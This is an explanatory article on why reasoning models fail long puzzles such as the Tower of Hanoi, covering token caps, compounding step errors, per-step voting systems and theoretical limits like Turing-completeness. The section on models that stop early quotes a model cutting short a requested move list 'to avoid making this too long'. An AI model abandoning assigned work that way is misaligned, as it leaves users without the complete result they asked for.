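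The changes strengthened the study's case on the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy still collapses at eight or nine discs, even without the puzzles whose solutions couldn't fit under the token cap.

### Writing a program for 15 discs

A full list of moves for 15 discs would take about 328,000 tokens. Opus and Lawsen avoided this problem by asking models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and report "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer. They give no success rates and acknowledge that they ran too few trials for firm statistics.

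Writing this program is a different task from writing the list of moves. The standard program moves n discs by moving the upper n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moving the largest disc to the goal, and then moving the n − 1 discs on top of it. The programs for three discs and 15 discs differ only in one number, so n no longer measures how much the model has to do. The computer that runs the program works out the 32,767 moves for 15 discs.

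Shojaee and colleagues object to tests that let models answer by writing a program, because code for these puzzles is well known and probably appears in the models' training data. A correct program may therefore show only that the model remembers it. They compare this to a student in a mathematics exam asking to use software instead of integrating by hand. Whether a model with a computer is still the same system is a separate question.

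The Lua test does show that models could produce a correct procedure for the puzzle, which may be why supplying the Hanoi algorithm didn't help in Apple's experiment. Together, the two experiments suggest that the models had a correct procedure but couldn't carry it out over hundreds of moves.

Opus and Lawsen think this distinction undermines Apple's conclusion, since writing out moves is closer to typing than to reasoning. They point out that the Tower of Hanoi needs no search, whereas River Crossing has much shorter solutions but requires the solver to explore many possibilities. Shojaee and colleagues consider carrying out logical steps exactly to be part of reasoning. The dispute is therefore partly about what "reasoning" means, which further experiments won't settle, though they can show whether a larger budget would have prevented the failures.

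### Models that stop early

Opus and Lawsen also argue that the models may have chosen not to finish. They quote a model's response from an informal replication on Twitter: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A scoring program that looks for a complete list of moves counts this as a failure, even if every listed move is correct and the model could have continued.

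The quotation proves that such responses occur, but one example can't show how common they are or whether they explain the failures at eight discs. Many of the failures Apple recorded were wrong moves near the start of the list, which one wouldn't expect from a model that stops a correct list early.

Stopping early could still cause wrong moves indirectly, because a model that cuts its reasoning short and guesses the list may produce a complete list that contains mistakes. The decline in reasoning near the collapse fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that has lost track of the puzzle and has nothing useful left to write. Testers have to make the model do the work in small pieces to tell the two explanations apart.

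### Asking for a few moves at a time

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi in stages. Each prompt gave the model the current position of the discs and asked for only the next few moves. The next prompt continued from the resulting position, until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. This kept each response short and prevented the context window from filling up. The team tried puzzles with three to ten discs, ten times each.

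Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently with about eight or more discs. With ten trials per size, even ten failures can't rule out a 20% success rate. But this is the best evidence that a shortage of output tokens didn't cause the Hanoi collapse.

Working in stages changes the task slightly. A model that writes the whole list in one go can follow a recurring pattern, but in this test it had to find the next move from a position in the middle of the solution. It can do this by going through the discs from largest to smallest and working out where each one has to be before the larger ones can move. That takes about one decision per disc, so eight for eight discs, which is not much for a reasoning model. The extra work therefore probably doesn't explain the failures, though it might if the model never learned this method.

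The number of tokens per request also rose with the size of the puzzle and then fell once the model began to fail, much as in Apple's study. Each request asked for only a fixed number of moves, so a long answer can't explain the drop. The comparison is imperfect because trials that failed early contributed only their first few requests to the average.

In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves. Performance got worse, and the pair began to struggle at four discs. They usually made no illegal moves, but they moved discs back and forth in endless loops and kept using many tokens. Performance can therefore collapse even when the amount of reasoning doesn't decline.

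On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved even a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four when the team used only puzzles that had solutions. A simple method solves this puzzle in 197 crossings. One pair stays in the boat and ferries the other 99 pairs across one at a time, making 99 trips across and 98 trips back. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no one breaks the rule.

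A plan of that length is not much shorter than the 255 moves needed for eight discs, so the number of moves alone can't explain the model's trouble with the Tower of Hanoi. In the ferry plan, only the names change from one trip to the next, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the current position of the discs.

River crossings with four or five pairs and a boat for three were the hardest, taking the most tokens and having the lowest success rates. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that these puzzles have very few solutions and fall between two easier groups. Part of this explanation can't be right, because it counts puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier, when by the team's own rule they have no solution. The measurements don't depend on the explanation, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, although the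 models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. That failure was therefore due to the particular models or test conditions, not a general limit of reasoning models.

### Letting the model see the board

Even when a model solves the puzzle in stages, it has to work out how the board changes within each group of moves. Su and colleagues removed this need in a test published in October 2025. Each tool call moved one disc, and the software then showed the model the new position. The software also blocked illegal moves, and the model could see the whole history of the game.

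Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 did worse this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got caught in loops, returning to earlier positions and repeating the moves they had made from there. With eight discs, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Legal moves never make the Tower of Hanoi unsolvable, so the models could always have recovered, but they didn't choose moves that led towards the goal.

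The interactive test used the versions of these models without long reasoning, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models. Su and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

Their comparison test is more relevant to Apple's claim. In it, reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek-R1, wrote complete solutions for up to eight discs. They did better than the other models but still collapsed at the larger sizes. The cap was 30,000 tokens, less than half of Apple's, but no response reached it, so it can't explain these failures. The models may have stopped reasoning too soon, however.

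### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, each sorted into levels of difficulty. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At the fourth level, only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded.

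It is hard to tell whether the token budget contributed to the collapses that Utsho and colleagues reported. They didn't raise the token limit as the puzzles grew, and they used "collapse" for any response without a complete, readable solution within the budget. The term could therefore cover a model that ran out of tokens, one that stopped early and one that produced garbled moves.

Context window size doesn't explain which models succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded with a window of about 164,000 tokens, while GPT-5 Pro, with 400,000, and a Qwen model, with a million, both failed at the fourth level.

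GPT-5 Pro's failure at the Tower of Hanoi is also surprising because the model had the best overall results in the study. It solved about 80% of the puzzles and handled difficult logic problems that most other models failed. Its failure therefore doesn't look like a general weakness in reasoning. It could come from a limit on answer length, early stopping, or particular difficulty with long lists of moves, but the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

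BeyondBench avoids part of this problem. Srivastava and colleagues estimate how many tokens a solution needs and exclude any puzzle whose shortest solution would exceed the model's output limit. They also leave a large margin for reasoning. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, they stop at eight discs, where the list of moves takes less than a tenth of the limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on their ten hardest tasks, which include the Tower of Hanoi, so models still make many mistakes when the answer fits within the limit. The average doesn't show how many of these mistakes come from Hanoi puzzles.

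These experiments all used models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether or where its accuracy would collapse. A useful test would give a current model the same puzzle sizes, vary the output cap, and record whether each failed answer hit the cap, stopped early or contained a wrong move.

### Which failures the budget explains

The evidence supports different explanations for different parts of Apple's original results:

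| Failure | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 discs or more | The output cap is enough to cause it |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 discs | The cap may contribute if the model writes a full draft first |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 11 discs | Mostly mistakes in carrying out the solution, perhaps made worse by early stopping |
| River Crossing, six or more pairs with a boat for three | The puzzle has no solution |
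| River Crossing, three pairs | A weakness of the models tested |
| Checker Jumping, four checkers of each colour | A weakness of the models tested, since the solution has only 24 moves |

The row for 8 to 11 discs is the least certain. The staged test and the comparison test by Su and colleagues make the output cap an unlikely cause at eight discs, but no one has tested each larger size as carefully. Early stopping is also hard to rule out, because a model can end its reasoning too soon under any cap. For these puzzles, the critics were wrong to blame the output cap, but Apple's researchers also had too little evidence to call the failure fundamental. Small errors that add up over hundreds of moves could cause the same collapse, and a later system that divided the work into single steps completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves.

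## Errors that add up over long chains of steps

A model can have enough layers for each step of a task and enough tokens to write every step down, and still make a mistake. If one mistake spoils the result, even a small error rate makes failure likely on a long enough task. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

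### The argument for exponential decay

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known version of this argument at a debate in March 2023. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, reproduces the posts in which he summarised it. All the correct answers to a question form a tree, in which each token picks a branch. Let e be the probability that a token leaves the tree. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

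P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun granted that training can make e smaller, but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". In his view, a solution would require models that don't write one token after another.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three premises behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun stated the second premise openly on his slide, which includes the words "assuming independence of errors", as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself.

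The argument does not require errors to be independent. Let pₜ be the probability that step t is right if all earlier steps were right. The probability that all T steps are right is then exactly p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T. If none of these numbers rises above 0.999, for example, the product shrinks at least exponentially as T grows. The argument therefore assumes that the chance of error at each step stays above some positive minimum even when all earlier steps were right, and that errors are never corrected.

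An average error rate isn't enough to establish such a minimum. Suppose half of all attempts make no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate at every step. The average is 1%, but 57% of attempts get through 100 steps, most of them from the error-free half. If every attempt had a 1% error rate, 37% would get through.

The choice of unit also matters. For a model to get half of its 10,000-token answers right, the error rate per token, e, would have to be about 0.00007. A rate that low is possible because many tokens carry almost no risk of error, such as the choice between "so" and "therefore". It makes more sense to count steps of the task. With T steps and accuracy p on each, the formula becomes pᵀ.

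### Errors in logic puzzles and number lists

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of decay in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They described each task as a graph of small operations, most of which use the results of earlier ones, so they could see where in a calculation a model went wrong.

One task was a logic-grid puzzle, also known as Einstein's puzzle. Several people live in a row of houses, and the solver works out each person's name, pet, car and so on from a list of clues. Each step uses the fewest clues needed to fill in at least one more cell of a grid, and later steps rely on the cells already filled in.

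Another task used dynamic programming, a method that builds the solution to a problem from the solutions to smaller versions of it. The model receives a list of whole numbers and has to choose those with the highest total, without choosing two neighbours. One can solve this by going through the list from right to left and writing down the best total available from each position onwards. If aᵢ is the number at position i, the best total from there is

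bᵢ = max(bᵢ₊₁, aᵢ + bᵢ₊₂, 0).

For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the totals from right to left are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, and the best choice is 3 and 5. If the solver writes 4 instead of 5 for the third position, the total for the second position is still 7, because the larger option doesn't use the wrong total. But the total for the first position becomes 7 instead of 8.

Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on larger ones. Worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but it still fell to zero as the problems grew. On a third task, multiplication, GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right.

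Dziri and colleagues also distinguished local errors, where the model gets an operation wrong despite correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it does the operation correctly on wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, and the share of fully correct operations fell towards zero deeper in the graph. This is what one would expect if models make occasional mistakes that then spread. On the puzzles and number lists, models often wrote the right value after a wrong calculation, which Dziri and colleagues took as a sign of memorisation.

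Their training experiments point to a different problem. They trained GPT-3 on about 142,000 lists of up to five numbers, and on puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes. The model then solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, such as lists of six to ten numbers. Training on step-by-step solutions didn't change this.

Constant accuracy per step can't produce that result. If a model solves 99% of lists with five numbers, and a list with ten numbers takes twice as many steps, it should solve about 98% of those. GPT-3 must have become much less accurate at each step, probably because it had learned something that worked only for short lists. Dziri and colleagues found that models were more often right when the training data contained the same partial calculations. That is a failure of learnability, which can occur without errors accumulating.

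*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical version of the argument, which allows for some recovery. Let ε be the probability of an error at a step when the previous result was right. Let c be the highest probability that a step leads from a wrong result back to the right one. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c.

This upper bound falls exponentially, but it levels off at c/(c + ε) instead of zero. With an error rate of 1%, the bound levels off at about 1% if c is 0.01%, 50% if c is 1%, and 90% if c is 9%. How pessimistic the result is therefore depends almost entirely on c.

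Dziri and colleagues argue that c is tiny because a model that starts from a wrong value can reach the right one only by luck, which becomes less likely as the number of possible values grows. Their argument leaves out deliberate repair, in which a model notices a contradiction, goes back and fixes the cause. Dziri and colleagues note that their mathematical results apply to any imperfect problem solver, so a person who never checks their work would fail in the same way.

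### How step accuracy sets the horizon

If step accuracy is constant and nothing repairs errors, one can calculate how long a task a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the formula from LeCun's premises. Let s be the success rate one demands. The horizon H is the number of steps at which pᵀ falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
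|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times as long, but on a test of single steps, an improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would look like almost no progress. Sinha and colleagues therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the same argument, that small gains in step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that models complete, such as the growth METR has measured.

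A model with any fixed step accuracy below 1 will usually fail once the chain is long enough, but that length depends on the accuracy, so the formula gives no single length at which every model fails. To complete a million steps half the time, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million steps, which is demanding, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

A constant error rate per move can also produce what looks like a sudden collapse, as in Apple's puzzles. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate is roughly squared. At the same error rate per move, a model that succeeds 90% of the time with seven discs would succeed 43% of the time with ten and 3% of the time with twelve.

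Correcting errors can greatly lengthen the horizon. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 immediately catches and fixes 90% of its errors, its effective step accuracy rises to 0.999 and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. More generally, fixing a share r of the errors multiplies the horizon by about 1/(1 − r). But if the model also spoils one correct step in 1,000 while checking, its horizon is only about 350 steps.

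A model may also notice an error much later. Miranda proposes describing this as a chain with two states, on track and off track, with some chance of moving from each state to the other. If the model has a 1% chance of leaving the track at each step and a 9% chance of returning, its chance of being on track approaches 90% as the task gets longer. This is the same limit as in the bound from *Faith and Fate*, but with a much higher chance of recovery. Miranda suggests testing which formula fits systems that work with an automatic checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but has not reported any results.

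The task determines whether a late correction counts. A reasoning model can correct a draft before it answers, but an illegal move stays in a list it has already submitted.

### Testing the premises on a running sum

Sinha and colleagues measured step accuracy with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a table of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. Each turn, the prompt included one word, and the model had to add that word's value to a running total. If the first three words are worth 45, −12 and 30, the correct replies are 45, 33 and 63. The models had all the facts and instructions they needed, so a wrong total was a mistake in carrying out the steps.

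The first experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both started out almost perfect.

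To find out whether the error rate was rising, Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. They counted an update as correct if the model added the new value correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell over the conversation, so assuming a constant error rate was too optimistic here.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfect.

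The models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong replies, and increasing model size didn't prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a text with a series of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

One error therefore makes the next more likely in these models, so errors are not independent. This doesn't lower the chance of a flawless run, because the history contains no errors until the first one occurs. It matters for tasks that allow a few errors or a later repair, because the model becomes less reliable just when it has to recover.

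Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. For models without a thinking mode, deleting earlier parts of the conversation helped, but asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

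In another experiment, models had to add up many words in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed with as few as four words, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, handled more than 100. The depth of a forward pass doesn't explain V3's failure, because a model could in theory do the additions in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

They measured these lengths at 80% accuracy, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The last column below gives the error rate that would produce each length if errors were constant and independent:

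| Model | Words added in one turn | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 | Below 1 in 450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

Only the final total counted, so these rates exclude errors that the models made and then corrected. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well handle longer lists.

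The researchers also had models answer several times and took the most common total, but this increased the length only slightly. Voting works far better when done at every step.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly. MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode.

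The system calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes that position to the next call. No call includes a long history, and the model's error rate per move hardly changed as the number of discs grew.

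For each move, the system collects replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

To succeed at the whole task, the system has to win this vote more than a million times in a row. The formula gives the following success rates for 20 discs:

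| Accuracy of one reply | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Even a model that is wrong one time in ten would succeed about 98% of the time with a required lead of eight votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps T, so the number of calls grows in proportion to T · ln T.

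The calculation also helps to explain why voting on whole answers is so much weaker. A reply with m steps is completely right with probability pᵐ, so the number of replies needed to get enough matching correct ones grows exponentially with m. With 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, only about one reply in 23,000 would be correct.

Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a sample of moves and calculated what the full run would cost with each for a 95% chance of success. Reasoning models were not clearly more accurate on single moves, and gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest of the closed models, saving thousands of dollars. The run required a lead of three votes, so it took at least 3.1 million replies.

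The formula assumes that errors on repeated attempts at the same move are independent, which was only roughly true. In a trial with 10,000 moves, the model was run twice and got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the model repeated errors on some moves far more often than chance would produce, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system reduced this problem by discarding replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

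MAKER's success doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini could solve the puzzle alone. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves, and ordinary software kept track of the position and counted the votes. This setup had much greater resources than Apple's tests allowed.

Still, every reply came from a model that writes one token after another, just as in LeCun's argument. Voting removed most errors before they could affect the next move, which made the exponential decay extremely slow but didn't eliminate it. With a reply accuracy of 0.999 and a required lead of three votes, about one move in a billion would go wrong. At 30 discs, which take over a billion moves, the success rate would drop to 34%, and a lead of four votes would bring it back to 99.9%. As long as the required lead can grow with the task, the decay doesn't limit how long the task can be.

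### Steps on which the majority is wrong

Voting works only if the model is right more often than wrong at every step. If only 40% of its replies to some step are right, requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. The same formula gives the correct answer a 23% chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and a 2% chance when it is ten.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checker Jumping, the puzzle from Apple's study in which red and blue checkers swap sides. They gave models the solution strategy and, as in MAKER, asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini did not exceed 8% at any step. In Checker Jumping with 12 or more checkers of each colour, the model made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty with 15 of each colour.

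A high average accuracy can hide a step that the model usually gets wrong. With 13 checkers of each colour, the puzzle takes 195 moves. If a model gets one particular move right 40% of the time and never fails on the others, its average accuracy per move is 99.7%. Requiring a three-vote lead for each move would almost guarantee success if the errors were spread evenly, but the system fails 77% of the time when they all fall on one move.

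Dividing a task into isolated steps also takes away a chance to recover. A call that receives only the current position can't tell that an earlier call made a wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their method, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context when a step seems difficult:

1. Ask for the next move several times. If all the replies agree, accept the move.
2. If they disagree, ask the model to write out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and also from the one before it.
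3. Discard any sequence that contradicts the moves already made.
4. Take the vote for the next move from the remaining sequences, and continue until one move is three votes ahead.

Writing several moves ahead can expose a mistake, because a wrong move may soon lead to a position where the strategy no longer works. Writing ahead slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on easy steps but raised it on the hardest ones. GPT-5.2 tended to continue correctly once its first move was right, so correct earlier moves can help a model, just as earlier errors can harm it.

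With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour in 76% of runs, whereas running each step in isolation failed beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved it with 17, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so some of the hard steps might become easier if the models reasoned for longer. The hard steps also differed from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the models rather than the puzzle, and that a second model could help with steps the first usually gets wrong.

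To predict where a system will fail, we need to know its average accuracy per step, its accuracy on the hardest steps, and the chance that it repairs an error. LeCun's argument uses a single number, e, for all three and gives no value for it. But when a model works through a long list without checks, the chance of a fully correct result does decay as severely as he described. At a constant step accuracy of 99.9%, a list of 10,000 steps would come out right about once in 22,000 attempts.

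## What "in principle" means for a trained model

A larger token budget, voting at every step, or splitting the task into small pieces can each fix a failure without changing the model's weights. The claim that a model cannot do a task in principle means that no such help would be enough. The obstacle could lie in the problem itself, the model's design, its training, or the particular weights that training produced. Claims about these obstacles need different evidence, and a new model can overturn some of them but not others.

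### Four possible obstacles

Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve every case. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. No computer can solve this problem in general, including a language model with unlimited tokens and tools. But the proof rules out only a method that works for every program and input. A model can still tell that a program will stop if it only counts to ten.

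Other problems can be solved by a known procedure, but probably not by a fast one. In Blocks World, one of the puzzles in Apple's study, the solver has to rearrange stacked blocks. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* (1992) that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists. If they are right, no transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can always find the shortest plan. But finding some plan is easy if there is enough room on the table. One can unstack all the blocks and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Apple's test accepted any legal plan, so the difficulty of finding the shortest one doesn't explain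 the failures on that test.

A model's design can also impose a limit that no choice of weights removes. A state-space model such as Mamba carries a memory of fixed size from token to token, whereas an ordinary transformer can look back at the whole text. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that no state-space model can add numbers of every length, however much reasoning it writes. Once the model has read the question, everything it writes depends on the state of its memory. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, but the sums of two 302-digit numbers can take more values than that, so some questions with different answers must leave the memory in the same state. As the numbers get longer, the error rate approaches 100%. A real model's memory holds far more than 1,000 bits, so its limit lies at much longer numbers.

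Training may also fail to find suitable weights that exist. This probably happened with the odd-or-even question, on which the models of Xu, Yu and colleagues did little better than chance without written reasoning. Threshold circuits of constant depth can answer that question, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that sufficiently wide transformers can do everything such circuits can.

The narrowest claim is that one trained model fails at a task whatever resources it is given. One version of GPT-3 may be an example. Dziri and colleagues trained it on short lists of numbers, and it failed on longer ones. The task has a fast method, which a transformer with suitable weights could follow step by step. But nobody has tested this model under every resource allowance, so the claim is only a well-founded suspicion.

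A limit that comes from the problem itself applies to every future system, while one that comes from a model's design applies only to systems with that design. We can infer much less about next year's models from the other two kinds of limit, because developers can change the training.

### What Turing-completeness proves

People who doubt that language models have a ceiling in principle often point out that transformers are Turing-complete. A class of machines is Turing-complete if, for every procedure a Turing machine can carry out, some machine in the class can carry it out too, on inputs of any length.

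*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved this for transformers, and a fuller version appeared in 2021. Its transformer runs once for each step of the Turing machine, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's later construction, but passes lists of numbers between runs instead of tokens. The proof also relies on hard attention and on fractions of unlimited precision. *Big Bird* (2020), which describes a transformer for long texts, calls unlimited precision unrealistic, but notes that without it transformers would be bounded finite-state machines and so not Turing-complete.

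*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention, which real models use. The transformer it constructs imitates a counter machine, which has a few counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Each token the model writes names one of the machine's operations. A counter's current value is its starting value plus all the changes recorded so far, so the model only has to count tokens, which softmax attention does well.

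This proof shows that the computation is possible, but it doesn't address speed. Before the counter machine can work on an ordinary text, the model has to turn the text into numbers by writing dummy tokens until the total length of the text, in binary, spells out the input. For an input of 100 symbols, that takes more than 2¹⁰¹ tokens, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is far too many for anyone to ever generate.

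Turing-completeness also means that for every procedure, some set of weights can carry it out, which doesn't tell us what any particular weights can do. One set of weights could in theory be enough for all procedures, because some Turing machines can imitate any other from a description of it, but someone would have to show that a chatbot's own weights work this way. There is some evidence of this for models with external memory. According to Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans found in 2023 that an existing language model could perform every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language.

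### Finite windows and finite computers

The usual objection to these proofs is that real models have finite context windows. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states. If the model always picks the most likely token, the text in the window determines what it writes next, and there are only finitely many possible texts that fit in the window.

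A context window can hold only a finite number of different texts, but a window of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold 10^5,000,000 of them. Every real computer is also finite, so by the same reasoning a laptop is only a finite-state machine. People still call laptops general-purpose computers because they have so many states that the limit rarely matters. The window stores about two megabytes of information, which is small but not absurdly so compared with the 16 gigabytes of memory in an ordinary laptop.

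This reply shows that finiteness alone is not a weakness specific to language models, but the reply helps less when a task needs more space than the model has. For example, listing the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes about ten million tokens, which is too many for a context window of one million.

The comparison with a laptop also fails for added memory. A laptop's owner can attach another disk, and the same program will then handle larger files. Proofs about transformers often assume a larger window or more precise numbers for longer inputs. Cui and colleagues argue that such proofs, in which they include those by Pérez and Jiang, describe a family of different models, one for each input length, much like a family of circuits. Surveys differ on how much precision the proof by Jiang and colleagues needs. Cui and colleagues list it as unbounded, while Kolaitis and Sengupta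 give the logarithm of the input length, but in both accounts the required precision grows with the input.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed weights and precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its reasoning. With fixed precision, the codes that mark positions eventually repeat, and attention to some tokens becomes so small that it rounds to zero. The theorem doesn't give the length at which a particular model fails.

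What happens when a text outgrows the window depends on the surrounding software. Cui and colleagues kept the window and precision fixed and compared several ways of managing the text:

| What the software does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces earlier text with a summary of limited length | At most what a machine with constant memory can |
| Reads from the front of the text, deletes one token and adds one at the end | Whatever fits into memory proportional to the input |
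| Does the same but can add two tokens per step | Everything a Turing machine can |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Everything a Turing machine can |

The method in the second row works with a window of only two tokens, because the software keeps the rest of the text in a queue and the model repeatedly reads from the front. If the summarising system's summary has a fixed maximum length, the system can't check whether two arbitrarily long texts are the same, because its summary of the first text can't preserve every possible difference. The construction by Brösamle and Eckstein avoids this limit by letting the summary grow with the used part of the tape, but it needs a larger window for larger problems.

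The reply about finite computers also doesn't address limits that come from the weights, because a language model may never have learned a correct procedure, whereas a laptop runs a correct program almost without error.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

Pérez and colleagues warned that Turing-completeness doesn't ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even, shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be and how writing out steps can close it.

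Parity is difficult to answer immediately because changing any one symbol has to change the answer. Qiao and colleagues proved that in a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last can change the final numbers by at most

C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n,

where n is the length of the text and C depends on the model. With three layers, the bound is 0.048 C for 1,000 tokens but only 0.00019 C for a million. The scores for "odd" and "even" must therefore move closer together as the list grows. Weights that keep them apart correctly can exist for any given length, but they have to be very finely balanced, which may be why training rarely finds them.

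Jiang and colleagues describe a way to solve parity with written steps. Suppose the model has to decide whether the number of a's in a text is even. It writes one marker for each pair of a's:

1. If the number of a's is greater than twice the number of markers, write another marker.
2. If the two numbers are equal, accept.
3. If the number of a's is smaller, reject.

With six a's, the model writes three markers and accepts, because 6 = 2 × 3. With five, it also writes three markers but rejects, because 5 is less than 6. Each decision requires only two counts and a comparison.

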